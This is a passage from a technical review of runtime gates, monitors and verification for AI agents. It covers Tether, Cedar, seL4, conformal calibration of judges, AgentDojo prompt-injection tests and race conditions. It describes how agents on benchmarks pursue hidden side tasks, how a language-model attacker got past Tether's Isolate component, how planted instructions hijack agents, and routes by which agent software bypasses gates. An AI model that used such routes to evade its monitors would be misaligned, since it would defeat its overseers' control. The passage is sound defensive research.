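They left out runs that needed outside services they couldn't emulate, and runs they couldn't replay to the end. They kept the remaining runs only if every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can record and model. This left 344 adversarial and 1,590 benign runs. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to judge proposed actions. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and task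 settings added to its instructions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked (of 199) | Benign runs blocked (of 218) | LinuxArena: attacks blocked (of 145) | Benign runs blocked (of 1,372) | Overall: attacks / benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 | 5 | 145 | 69 | 100% / 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 | 77 | 142 | 78 | 91.6% / 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 | 32 | 143 | 23 | 89.2% / 3.5% |

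Tether missed nothing, but the selection favours it because the remaining runs were the ones whose actions it could model. The selection also removed attacks that can be recognised only by reading the content, where a language model ought to have the advantage. The team had also refined the policy by testing successive versions on benchmark runs, so the figures don't show how well it would do on attacks that weren't used to design it. They did, however, set the labels and lists for each task using only the description of the main task, not information about the side task.

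The result on false blocks is less one-sided. With the policy in its instructions, Auto Mode wrongly blocked fewer runs than Tether overall, and about a third as many on LinuxArena. But it missed more attacks than in its default setting, partly because it was inconsistent about hosts the policy didn't permit. Its verdict on the same run could also change between trials.

Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, often while installing software, and seven involved hosts that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to stop these 57, and perhaps a user would agree. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files. Tether can't tell whether the agent used their contents. Even a low rate of false blocks matters if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether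 at these rates would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

Some of the runs outside the main evaluation required a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Sistla and colleagues estimate that this was true of 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, though it isn't fully clear whether these are shares of all the runs they could replay or only of those outside the main evaluation. For example, an agent with permission to edit a source file may insert harmful code, and the data flows the same way as in a useful edit. Many other runs used databases or background processes. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it doesn't model what happens inside them.

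A count of zero misses can also follow almost automatically from how misses are defined. *LEANGUARD* (2026) puts a policy written in Lean between customer-service agents and their tools. On the benchmark τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids without the gate and none with it. The same policy decides which calls to block and which calls count as forbidden, so zero is the expected result for a working gate. The more informative result is that the agents' success at their tasks didn't change significantly when the gate gave them feedback.

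### Where Tether's proof stops

The Lean theorems about Tether concern eleven abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A program run in a Linux terminal instead makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, read some bytes or send data to an address, and one command can make thousands of them. A separate component, Isolate, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls, holds back its network requests, and works out which abstract actions took place. The policy engine then decides whether the command's effects may become permanent.

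No theorem covers Isolate. If Isolate overlooks a copy, the policy engine correctly applies a correct policy to an incomplete account of what happened. Sistla and colleagues try to make Isolate err on the side of caution by having it assume that data flowed from one file to another whenever a program reads the first and then writes the second. They tested Isolate's code to check whether it catches every flow.

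One of their tests randomly generates a plan of file operations and gives it directly to the policy engine as a list of abstract actions. The test also turns the plan into real commands, choosing at random among the many ways to perform each operation in Linux, and runs them through Isolate. The two decisions and the two final sets of labels should match, and any difference reveals an error in the translation. In another experiment, a language model acted as an attacker and tried to get past the gate on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each.

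Both methods found errors in Isolate. As the team fixed them, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. Each fix removed an identifiable cause, but as with Anderson's tiger teams, an attacker's failure does not prove that no errors remain. Proving more theorems in Lean would not have exposed the errors that the two methods found, because the theorems all take the abstract actions as given.

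Besides Isolate, Tether's trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the software that records system calls, the disposable file system, the network proxy, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. The part with proofs is very small compared with all this. Linux alone has many millions of lines of code, far more than the system Anderson had considered too large to analyse.

### Cedar: a proof beside the program

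Tether's prototype runs its policies directly in Lean, so its policy engine is the same code that its proofs are about. Amazon's engineers instead wrote a model of the Cedar language in Lean and proved theorems about the model, but customers use a separate program written in Rust.

A Cedar policy consists of rules that permit or forbid requests. The engine allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) list seven properties they proved about the model. These include proofs that "forbid" always overrides "permit", that the engine refuses requests by default, and that every function terminates.

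Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, for instance because of a misspelled attribute name. If the faulty rule is a "forbid", the engine may allow the request that the rule was meant to stop. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks policies in advance. The team proved that a policy the validator accepts never produces a type error, as long as requests have the declared form. Most of the proof effort went into the validator, which accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

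The Lean model has 1,673 lines and the Rust program has 15,693. No proof shows that the two agree, so the engineers run both on millions of random policies and requests and look for disagreements. They test each property for six hours a day. The Lean model was slightly faster in these tests, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision against 10 for Rust. The engineers still shipped the Rust program because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and a failure in production might have required someone to trace a fault through C code that Lean had generated. In 2024, they judged that tools for proving Rust programs correct directly were not yet good enough.

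The team found four bugs while writing the model and proofs, and 21 through random testing. One of the four would have made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Testing had missed it because the chance of generating such an input was extremely low. Testing also found six bugs by checking that the parser, which reads the text of a policy, gave back the original policy. Proofs could not have found these because the parser had no model. When the two versions disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. In one case, the model wrongly rejected valid network addresses. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string differently, and the team eventually removed the feature.

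Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. The most serious for a gate was in the Rust code that decides whether one item belongs to another, such as a user to a group. The theorems about the model were true, but the program could still have given wrong answers. The engineers fixed this bug before they made Cedar open source.

### seL4: a proof down to the code

The developers of seL4 closed this gap for a much larger project. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that the C code does only what its specification permits, and that the specification enforces security properties. For some configurations, they also verified that the compiled machine code does what the C code does, so users of those configurations don't have to trust the compiler.

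Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4, suitably configured, provides non-interference, the property that the gate in the diary example couldn't enforce. A proof about the code can establish this property because such a proof covers all executions at once. The result doesn't rule out information leaks through timing.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. The original proof had 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, as the team extended the results and kept them up to date with the kernel.

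seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, which include about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, 1,200 lines that start the system, correct hardware, and devices that don't overwrite the kernel's memory. An engineer can inspect these specific items one by one. Tether's list is no longer than seL4's, but it includes all of Linux as a single item.

The seL4 developers report no functional-correctness defects in verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They also report finding small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. A "defect" here means a departure from the specification, and the developers still test verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they intended. The record nevertheless suggests that errors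 in a well-verified system will be just outside the proof, as Isolate is in Tether.

Closing Cedar's gap in the same way would take a lot of work. Its evaluator and authoriser, the parts that decide requests, have 4,877 lines of Rust. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof down to the code would need about 130,000 lines. The existing proofs about the model of these parts have 347. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since an operating-system kernel is harder to reason about than a program that evaluates rules. Language models that write proofs, as one did for Tether's invariants, may also reduce the labour, but they would not make it easier to state correctly what the program should do.

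## Rules that depend on meaning and on fallible judges

The transfer cap was easy to state because it began as a number. Most rules an organisation wants its AI systems to follow are written as sentences, such as "access must be authorised and auditable" or "treat suppliers fairly". Someone has to turn each sentence into a condition that a program can check, or decide that a program shouldn't check it.

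### From a written norm to a checkable rule

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a five-step method for doing this, starting from documents such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. Such documents set out responsibilities and risks but do not define a list of actions or a language for rules, so an organisation can satisfy them while its agent runs without a working gate.

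The method begins by extracting the objective from the standard or company policy. The next step rewrites it as a list of seven items:

*κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩*.

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* the kind of action, *r* the resource or outside effect that needs protection, *φ* the condition, *δ* the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate to a person), *ε* the evidence the decision leaves, and *o* the person accountable for the rule. For the transfer cap, *φ* is that the day's total to the recipient stays within 500 euros. For "treat suppliers fairly", *φ* is hard to write down.

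The third step asks whether the rule suits a gate. Koch considers a rule a strong candidate only if the gate can observe the relevant event before it happens, the rule is definite enough, people can tolerate the intervention, and a later review would come too late. The fourth step assigns the rule to one or more layers: the objective, the system's design (including which tools and passwords the agent gets), the gate, or later checks such as audits. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. Finally, someone specifies the evidence and names the owner.

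Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above 5,000 euros require human approval" both suit a gate, because the vendor and the price are known before the order goes out. He assigns "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review rather than to a gate. In his view, fairness, proportionality and effects on society require judgement in context, and a fixed rule would have to simplify them drastically. Fairness may also depend on how the agent would have ranked the same supplier under another name, which a gate can't determine from a single ranking.

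No experiments have tested the method, and Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their full clauses. No one yet knows whether two teams using the method would assign the same rule to the same layer.

The assistant's rule about personal data is a borderline case for a gate. The gate can read an email before it is sent, and nobody can recall it afterwards, but the rule isn't definite enough for a program to apply. The user could tighten the rule to "send nothing to anyone who is not on the approved list", which a gate can enforce exactly, but then the assistant could never write to the plumber. She could also narrow it to "never send my street address or phone number", which a program can check, but the email about her hospital stay would get through. Koch warns against turning a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb in this way. To apply the original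 rule, the gate has to ask a person or a judge.

### The dispute over specifying harm

Some researchers want to go much further and specify harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. "Safety" here has its broad everyday sense, not the technical sense defined by bad prefixes.

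The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the software. Without one, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can show that a transfer is no more than 500 euros, but not how the transfer affects people.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a specification that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, but they point to theoretical proposals for both, context-specific definitions, and the option of using several specifications at once. The guarantee could be a proof covering all inputs, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation.

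Much of their argument rests on the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports demanding more than tests, but it overlooks that engineers always knew what counted as a collapse, which is less clear for AI failures.

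Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Any guarantee would therefore be about a simplified model of the world. For example, engineers could guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground intact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that the modelling some proposals need is far beyond current science. He welcomes using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

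*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for more. While the system runs, a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a more cautious controller if the two don't match. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach never depended on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can include probabilities of harm.

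One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find sound approximations that weren't vacuous, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The argument about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. The charge of vacuity is more serious, because a specification that forbids every action is sound but leaves the system useless. A specification that keeps a machine from overheating can be both sound and useful, because it can limit the temperature, which a sensor can measure. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that an AI system won't exploit human psychology, and in that case nobody has a quantity to limit.

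By July 2026, the programme had made more progress on narrow rules than on harm. Ray describes a range of recent gates for agents as instances of the programme because each combines a policy language with a checker. Tether also fits because it has a model, a specification and proofs. Their specifications cover labels, hosts, amounts and permissions, which people chose because programs can check them. They show that guarantees relative to a model are possible for such rules, but not whether anyone can write a useful specification of harm in general.

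### Misses against false blocks

For personal data, a gate can use a judge that reads each draft email and returns a score *s*, which is higher the more likely the email seems to break the rule. The gate blocks the email if *s* is at or above a threshold *θ*. Two rates describe how well this works:

*miss rate = P(s < θ, given that the email breaks the rule)*

*false-block rate = P(s ≥ θ, given that the email complies)*.

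Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. For example, one of Ray's synthetic judges gives harmless actions scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and violations scores that follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the gate may miss 10% of violations, it has to block about 11% of harmless actions. This rises to about 20% at a miss rate of 5%, and to about 43% at 1%. This judge separates the two groups better than any of the real ones Ray later tested on his main benchmark.

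Ray's Theorem 2 shows that the trade-off between false blocks and misses has a hard limit. For a single decision based on fixed information, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. No ensemble of judges or wrapper using the same information can achieve a lower false-block rate at the same miss rate.

More information can lower the limit, but only for a capable judge. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call and all the text were identical. The cases in each pair differed in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the call can't do better than chance. When Ray supplied the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters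 did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with 0.5 billion never distinguished them.

### A certificate from examples

To choose the threshold, Ray uses conformal calibration, which requires a set of known violations. In this case they would be emails that people have confirmed contain personal data. Suppose there are *n* of them and the gate may miss a proportion *τ* of violations. The designer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets *θ* to the score in position

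*k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything.

With 39 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new violation is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking, it falls below the threshold with a probability of at most 2/40, or 5%.

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that all 40 violations, including the new one, would be equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption fails if all the examples are leaked phone numbers and the assistant begins to leak hospital appointments. The scores needn't follow a bell curve, and even a useless judge can receive a valid certificate, though its gate will block a great many harmless emails. The 5% is an average over the sets of examples the designer might have collected, so a gate calibrated on an unlucky set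 may miss more.

An agent takes many actions in an episode, meaning one complete run on a task, and small risks add up. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the gate misses each with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*.

Ray's Theorem 4 divides an episode's target risk by its number of steps. To keep the risk for a 20-step episode at or below 5%, the target for each step is 0.25%, and the formula needs at least 399 violations to give any threshold other than "block everything". The designer can avoid this division by calibrating on whole episodes, but then the episodes must be exchangeable.

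### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray tested 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Of the 132 instructions, 97 were legitimate tasks from users and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The judges saw each instruction without any tool call or history, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would perform in a working gate.

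At a 5% miss target, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything because there were too few examples. Even a perfect judge would have received the same threshold. For *k* to be at least 1, *(n + 1) × 0.05* must be at least 1, so *n*, the number of calibration examples, must be at least 19. Ray repeatedly split the 35 examples in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. That left 17 or 18 for calibration, which gives 0.90 or 0.95, so *k* rounds down to zero. Ray acknowledges that this is an effect of the small sample.

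At a 10% target, *k* is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half. A single attack that looks harmless can therefore lower the threshold a lot. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the gate missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. At a 20% target it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data aren't enough to confirm that it met the target.

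Calibrating on all 35 violations would have made the formula usable at 5%, but the gate would have been no more useful. The threshold would again have been the lowest score, which can't be higher than the lowest score in either half of the violations, so Gemma's gate would still have blocked most legitimate tasks. There would also have been no violations left to test it on.

Part of the difficulty is that the labels record whether an instruction came from a user or an attacker, and some attackers' goals contain nothing that reveals their origin. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters met the 10% target with a false-block rate of 3%. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released for general use, caught 85% of the violations in that set but 54% of the attacks from AgentDojo, with similar false-block rates of 9% and 10%. A good result on one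 set of violations is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge will do on another.

### How an agent reacts to a refusal

An agent that receives a refusal may give up, rephrase the email or try another tool. A miss rate measured on a fixed list doesn't account for these reactions, because the list stays the same whatever the gate does. Ray proves that data gathered without a gate cannot, in general, show what will happen with one.

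His proof compares two systems, such as two assistants that each propose two emails. Each assistant's first email breaks the rule with probability one half, and if that email goes through, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every email the same score. Without a gate, the two assistants produce identical records.

A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first email from both assistants. The first assistant then proposes a harmless email, which the gate can allow. The second proposes another email that breaks the rule with probability one half, so the gate has to block that too. On average, the gate blocks half a harmless email from the first assistant and one from the second. Any prediction of this number based only on judge scores and ungated records would be the same for both assistants, so it must be wrong for at least one.

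Theorem 3 shows how to calculate the gate's best strategy when the agent's reactions are known and the model has finitely many states. The gate should weigh the risk of the current action against the effect of a refusal on everything that follows. In an invented example, an agent whose proposal has been blocked tries once more. The retry is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one, but the judge gives both retries the same score. Ray limits the risk of an unsafe episode to 5%. Under that limit, a gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate without that memory and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. Nobody has a model like this for the agents in AgentDojo, so Ray ran them with and without gates.

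The agent was a model with 7 billion parameters, and every episode included an attempt to hijack it through planted instructions. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Gate | Proposed calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

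The stricter gate prevented about nine attacks in ten by blocking 78% of everything the agent proposed. (The 78% for Gemma was a share of legitimate instructions, so the match is a coincidence.) Compared with no gate, it resulted in 41 fewer successful attacks and about 70 fewer completed tasks. The losses were clearest on office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The more lenient gate caused little loss in task completion, but its effect on attacks across all tasks was not statistically significant.

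In a further comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the five to refusals that diverted the agent onto another path, though some may be ordinary variation between runs. For the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. The agent was weak, completing only a quarter of its tasks when nothing stopped it. A stronger agent might find more ways around a refusal or recover more sensibly from one.

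Calibration also assumes that nobody tampers with what the judge reads. An attacker who can alter that text can change the scores of violations, so the calibration examples no longer represent them and the certificate no longer holds. Theorem 5 gives a replacement. Let *δ* be the original limit on the risk for an episode of *H* steps. If alterations can raise the miss rate by at most *η* at any threshold, the risk is at most

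*δ + Hη*.

A designer can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only after establishing how large *η* could be. Tests can't establish this, because an untried alteration may be worse. The transfer cap and the revocation rule don't have this weakness, since neither depends on the judge.

### Carrying uncertainty through a sequence of actions

A threshold reduces each of the judge's scores to a yes or a no. Suppose a judge estimates a 45% probability that one message contains confidential data and a 25% probability that another does. With a threshold of 50%, both count as harmless, although the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead carry the probabilities through the agent's actions and apply one threshold to the total risk.

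In their main example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends it to an outside company. A is sensitive with a probability of 0.9 and B with a probability of 0.2, and the tool fails with a probability of 0.1. A leak from A requires both that A is sensitive and that the tool fails, which can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. So

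*P(leak) ≤ min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.30*.

If the three events were independent, the probability would be

*0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272*.

A gate that blocks at 30% would stop the email under the first calculation and allow it under the second. The second calculation assumes that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, this assumption lowers the risk of failure from 10% to 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time may well miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%. The first calculation holds whether or not the failures are related.

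For longer sequences, calculating the exact worst case involves every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this calculation with a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only single facts and pairs. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so the simplification can cause extra false blocks but no extra misses. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of guarantee as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

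On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, the method flagged every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, with almost no false blocks. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. With the limit at 20%, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of such runs on one benchmark. But the researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out runs too complex for the exact calculation. The results therefore show that the approximation is close to the exact answer on small problems, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

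The method also needs trustworthy probabilities as inputs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on labelled examples and using the upper end of a confidence interval for its failure rate. Even a tool that never fails in testing needs 59 trials to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 5%. They also assume that an attacker can't change these failure rates, so the method doesn't protect a gate whose judge reads text that an attacker can alter.

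Small risks can also add up over a long run. If nobody knows how the risks are related, the upper bound on the total risk is their sum, which can reach 100%. This happens when an agent combines ten files that each have a 10% chance of containing personal data. The gate will then block the result under any limit below 100%.

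## From the gate's decision to the effect in the world

Even with a perfect judge and a verified policy engine, a gate only produces a decision. Another program, the executor, has to carry out the action, for instance by sending a payment order to the bank. The effect can be wrong even when the decision is correct, in four ways. The action can change after the gate approves it. The facts behind the approval can change before the action takes effect. The agent can reach the same effect by a route that avoids the gate. Or the executor can do something the gate didn't approve.

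### Approving one exact action

Suppose the gate approves a payment of 150 euros to the plumber, and someone then replaces the account number in the request. The usual defence is a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole request. Changing one digit of the account number changes the digest, so the request no longer matches the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) requires each approval to include the identifier, target, operation and digest of one effect, which the component that makes the change checks when it makes it. Even a standing "Allow Always" permission must produce a separate approval for each exact effect.

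A digest covers only what the request contains. The request "Pay the account on the latest invoice" has the same digest after somebody swaps the invoice, so Wu and colleagues want every relevant value fixed before the decision. The gate also has to check what an approval was for. In one of Ferrando's tests, a report about an incident needed approval for that incident. When he removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report about one incident based on approval for another.

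A digest also cannot guarantee that the executor carries out the approved request correctly. A faulty executor can receive an approved request for 150 euros and send 1,500, so the executor belongs to the trusted computing base along with the gate.

### Two transfers and one budget

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes two agents that work for the same team. The team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent proposes to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and the other proposes to transfer 1 credit from Bob's.

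1. The gate checks Alice's transfer: 9 + 1 = 10, so it allows it.
2. The gate checks Bob's transfer. The total is still 9, so it allows this one too.
3. Alice's transfer takes effect, and the total becomes 10.
4. Bob's transfer takes effect, and the total becomes 11.

Both decisions were correct for the total that the gate read. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, a long-standing problem in computer security. A database that only checks for two programs changing the same account won't detect it, because one transfer debits Alice and the other debits Bob. The transfers conflict only through the team's budget. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that a single agent can run into the same problem when it reads a calendar in one step and assumes in a later step that nothing has changed.

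In one of Peng and Wu's tests, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When Cedar checked the transfers, with the current total supplied in each request, about 81 went through on average. Cedar's engine made no mistake. Its theorems cover its answer to a request given certain facts, but not later changes to those facts. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, protects the budget from the time of the check until the transfer takes effect, and it let through exactly 50. The test was designed to force collisions, so it doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

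### Atomic and split decisions

Fernandez argues in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) that a more sophisticated policy wouldn't prevent this race. He models execution as a labelled transition system, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. The gate governs the agent's actions, but it can't prevent, delay or reorder those of the environment, which includes other agents and users. Whether an action is admissible depends on the state in which it takes effect.

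In an atomic system, the decision and the resulting change are one arrow, so nothing can happen between them. A split system has one arrow for the decision and another for the execution, and the environment can act in between:

*s —decide→ s_D —environment acts→ s′ —execute→ s″*.

Here *s_D* is the original state with the decision recorded. The proof uses an action that is admissible in *s* but that the environment can make inadmissible. The split system allows the action in *s*. The environment then changes the state to *s′*, where the action is no longer admissible, but the system still executes it because its approval is recorded. In an atomic system, either the action executes before the environment acts, while it is still admissible, or the gate blocks it afterwards. For Bob's transfer, *s* is the state with 9 credits spent, the environment's action is Alice's transfer, and *s′* is the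 state with 10 credits spent.

Checking again just before execution shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the new check and the execution are still separate steps. Giving the policy engine fresher data has the same limitation.

Fernandez's assumptions are slightly too weak for this proof. They require that some action be admissible and that the environment can lead to a state where some action is inadmissible, but they don't require it to be the same action. A system with one action that is always admissible and another that never is would satisfy both assumptions, and splitting its decisions would do no harm. The proof works if the same action must meet both conditions, as in the example of the cap on transfers.

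The theorem is also close to a definition. Fernandez counts any lock or database transaction that closes the gap as a way of building an atomic system, so no such remedy could be a counterexample. His classification of existing products is more useful in practice. He puts Cedar, Amazon's cloud access controls and Open Policy Agent (another policy engine) in the split class, because each returns an answer and leaves other software to act on it. He considers only one system on his list, his own, fully atomic. A designer can still use a split engine inside a larger component that makes the check and the change together.

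A system can close the gap between the gate's decision and the action's effect without stopping all other operations. Peng and Wu require only that the outcome match some sequence in which operations happen one at a time, each checked against the state just before its effect. The system needs to protect only the facts that a policy reads, such as one team's budget, so other teams can keep working. In a test with 16 separate budgets and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, this approach completed 86 transfers a second, compared with 53 under a single shared lock.

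### Checking inside the write

If all the relevant facts are in one database, the executor can put the rule into the instruction that makes the change. For example, it can send the single instruction "add 1 to the total if the result is at most 10", rather than reading the total, checking it and writing the new value in separate steps. The database then prevents any other change to the total between the test and the addition.

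Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several kinds of check on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a role. They had a second program make a change between the check and the write. With a separate check beforehand, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. Checks built into the write or its transaction prevented all unsafe writes under the conditions they were designed for.

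These built-in checks differed in how much harmless work they stopped. One type blocks a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. The change might be that a data snapshot has failed validation, or only that someone has added an audit note. This check blocked 80% of the trials in which the change was harmless. A check of the safety conditions themselves blocked none of those trials, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions didn't cover.

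The version number also has to come from a reliable source. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and sometimes it happened to match the new version. The same trials produced no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the number itself.

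### Effects in somebody else's system

The plumber's money is at the bank, which won't run the gate's check inside its own transaction. The same problem arises with other outside services. In a pilot with GitHub, *Matoi* (2026) completes its authorisation immediately before sending a request, but the authorisation and GitHub's change are still separate steps.

The gate can instead reserve the money before it contacts the bank. Peng and Wu outline this approach for outside services but leave the design and testing to future work. Under the cap of 500 euros, the gate would test each proposal against

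*spent + reserved + v ≤ c*.

With 320 euros spent and 150 reserved, a simultaneous proposal of 100 fails because the total would be 570. When the bank confirms the payment, the gate moves the 150 from *reserved* to *spent*. If the payment doesn't go ahead, the gate has to release the reservation. The earlier cap gate's counter stayed at 470 after a second gate refused the payment, because the cap gate had in effect made a reservation and never released it.

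Sometimes the bank doesn't answer. *ZeroGate* (2026) notes that a crash can leave an approved action undone, while a lost response can hide one that succeeded. If the 150 euros did reach the plumber, releasing the reservation would let the agent send another 150, for a total of 620. Repeating the request could have the same result. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It makes a retry safe, but only if the bank supports it. The retry and recovery procedure in *AID-Guard* (2026) excludes services that have neither this kind of protection nor a shared transaction.

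In *AID-Guard*'s procedure for outside services, revoking access stops a request only if the revocation comes before the system commits to submitting it. A later revocation still prevents further requests. The assistant's rule about revoked access therefore has to specify whether "after" refers to the decision, the submission or the payment.

### When the gate asks a person

A gate can allow an action, refuse it, or escalate it to a person. In Fernandez's model, escalation only adds the request to a list of pending requests. If the person later approves the request, the action takes effect in the state at that time. That state may have changed since the gate checked the request, so the check may be out of date.

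Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action form a single step. The proof applies his main theorem again, with the person's decision in place of the gate's. Escalation therefore moves the problem to the moment when someone resolves the request. It may also make the problem worse, because a person can take hours to answer while other agents keep working.

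Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and Alice's one-credit transfer needs a manager's approval. While the manager is deciding, Bob's transfer takes the last credit. If the system treats the manager's approval as final, the total reaches 11. If it checks the budget again, it has to refuse a transfer that the manager has just approved.

Peng and Wu compared ways of handling such waits, in a test where other transfers competed for the same budgets. Rechecking kept the totals within the limits but invalidated every pending approval. A single lock for everyone preserved the approvals but blocked all unrelated transfers while they were pending. Reserving the credit preserved every approval and let some unrelated work continue, though with 64 teams only 12% of it finished during the wait. The team also can't use the credit while it is reserved, even if the manager eventually says no.

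### Other routes and exclusive credentials

These measures all depend on the action reaching the gate. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's software can produce an effect, and compare seven gate placements with having no gate. The most common type of system they reviewed is a gateway between an agent and its tools, which in its simplest form is certain to check only one of the 15 routes. Five routes, including programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended, bypass every gate placed outside the operating system's kernel, even when several such gates are combined.

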